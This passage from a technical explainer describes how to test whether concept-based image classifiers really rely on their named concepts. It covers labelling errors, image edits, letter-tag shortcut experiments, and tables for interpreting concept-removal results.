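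|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same with 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Correct labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3, another vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained head was almost perfect in every case because it could learn to use whatever the scores measured. With Grounding DINO's labels, the ideal head was barely better than guessing (2.8%), even though concept accuracy was 85%. The detector often failed to recognise these simple shapes. Most concepts are probably absent from any one image, so a model that rarely predicts any concept would still have high concept accuracy.

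Random label noise did little harm because the errors were unrelated to the network's activations and averaged out during training. Systematic errors don't average out, so if a labelling system marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the "boat" direction will move towards water.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking labelling systems by the correlation between their errors and the network's activations. This seems unreliable on its own. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so it would rank first, but its labels produced the worst ideal-head accuracy. A better check would also measure how large the errors are and whether the system detects concepts that are present.

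### Changing the image to check a label

For photographs, the correct rule from concepts to classes is usually unknown, but the experimenter can change a concept in the image and check whether the unit for that concept responds. Masking the crest should lower the "crest" unit's output more than masking an area of the same size elsewhere.

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, show how this can fail. In one image of a hummingbird, they masked the parts relevant to several concepts. The scores of several of these concepts rose, and two of the four concept predictions shown became wrong, but the model still identified the species correctly. One image doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Saralajew and colleagues' blurring experiment is stronger evidence that it is common, because they found that concept scores hardly depended on the parts named in the concepts.

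The experimenter can also replace the evidence with misleading evidence. De Santis and colleagues trained networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with letter tags (C, T and Z) on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. They tested each network on 200 wrongly tagged images per class. If a network still recognised a taxi with a Z on it, it relied more on the taxi than on the tag.

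Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, which now carried a T and which the networks mostly classified as taxis. The network trained only on tagged images classified any image without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not a Z was present. Someone who knew the training data might have listed "Z tag" as the reason for a zebra prediction, but the swapped tags showed that this would be wrong.

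A further test measures how much of the change in the prediction after an image edit comes through the edited concept's unit. Suppose "crest" contributes 1.2 in the concentrated version, and editing the crest out of the photograph lowers the margin from 3.35 to 1.5. If restoring only the "crest" activation to its original value raises the margin to 2.7, then 1.2 of the 1.85 drop came through the "crest" unit, and the other 0.65 came through other units that responded to the edit. If restoring "crest" made no difference, the removal test would have measured reliance on something other than the crest.

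Lee and colleagues removed movement concepts by direction, which is a useful partial check because they chose the concepts by meaning. But editing the input tests more directly whether the concepts' names are accurate.

### Reading the results together

The table below lists five possible patterns of results from the combined tests. In the noise test, the experimenter adds noise to only the top k concepts, matching its size to the removal. A separate comparison applies the same noise to k random active concepts.

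| Pattern | Top-k removal | Random removal | Noise on the top k | Keeping only the top k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated reliance | Most predictions flip | Few flip | More flips than on random concepts | Most survive |
| Diffuse reliance | Few flip | Few flip, with a similar margin drop | Few flips, as on random concepts | Few survive |
| Redundancy | Few flip | Few flip | Few flips | Most survive |
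| General fragility | Most flip | Most flip | Many flips, as on random concepts | Few survive |
| Bad ranking | Few flip | As many or more flip | No more flips than on random concepts | Few survive |

Diffuse reliance and a bad ranking can produce similar flip rates, but the margins help distinguish them. If the experimenter ranked the concentrated version's concepts backwards, removing the supposed top three would lower the margin less than removing a random three does on average. In the diffuse version, both removals lower the margin by the same amount.

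A small starting margin is enough to produce general fragility. If the diffuse version's constant were −4.5, its margin would be 0.35, and removing any three concepts would flip the prediction.

The pattern can also differ between images in a dataset. If half the images show concentrated reliance and half show redundancy, top-k removal will flip about half the predictions overall, a figure that describes neither group well. The experimenter should therefore compare the results image by image before interpreting them.

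| Pattern | Reading | Rival explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated reliance | A few units largely decide the prediction | The units have the wrong names, or any class's top concepts would produce that class | Edit the named feature in the image; keep the runner-up's top concepts instead |
| Diffuse reliance | Many concepts each contribute a little | The vocabulary splits one idea into many similar concepts | Remove related concepts as a group; extend the curve to larger k |
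| Redundancy | Other concepts can replace the top ones | The prediction needs so little evidence that almost any k concepts are enough | Remove the whole group; keep k random concepts |
| General fragility | Small disturbances change the prediction, whichever concepts they affect | The replacement value creates unrealistic activations | Separate images by starting margin; try other replacement values |
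| Bad ranking | The listed concepts are not the most influential ones | Reliance is diffuse, so no ranking would find a dominant few | Remove the bottom k; rank again by contribution to the margin |
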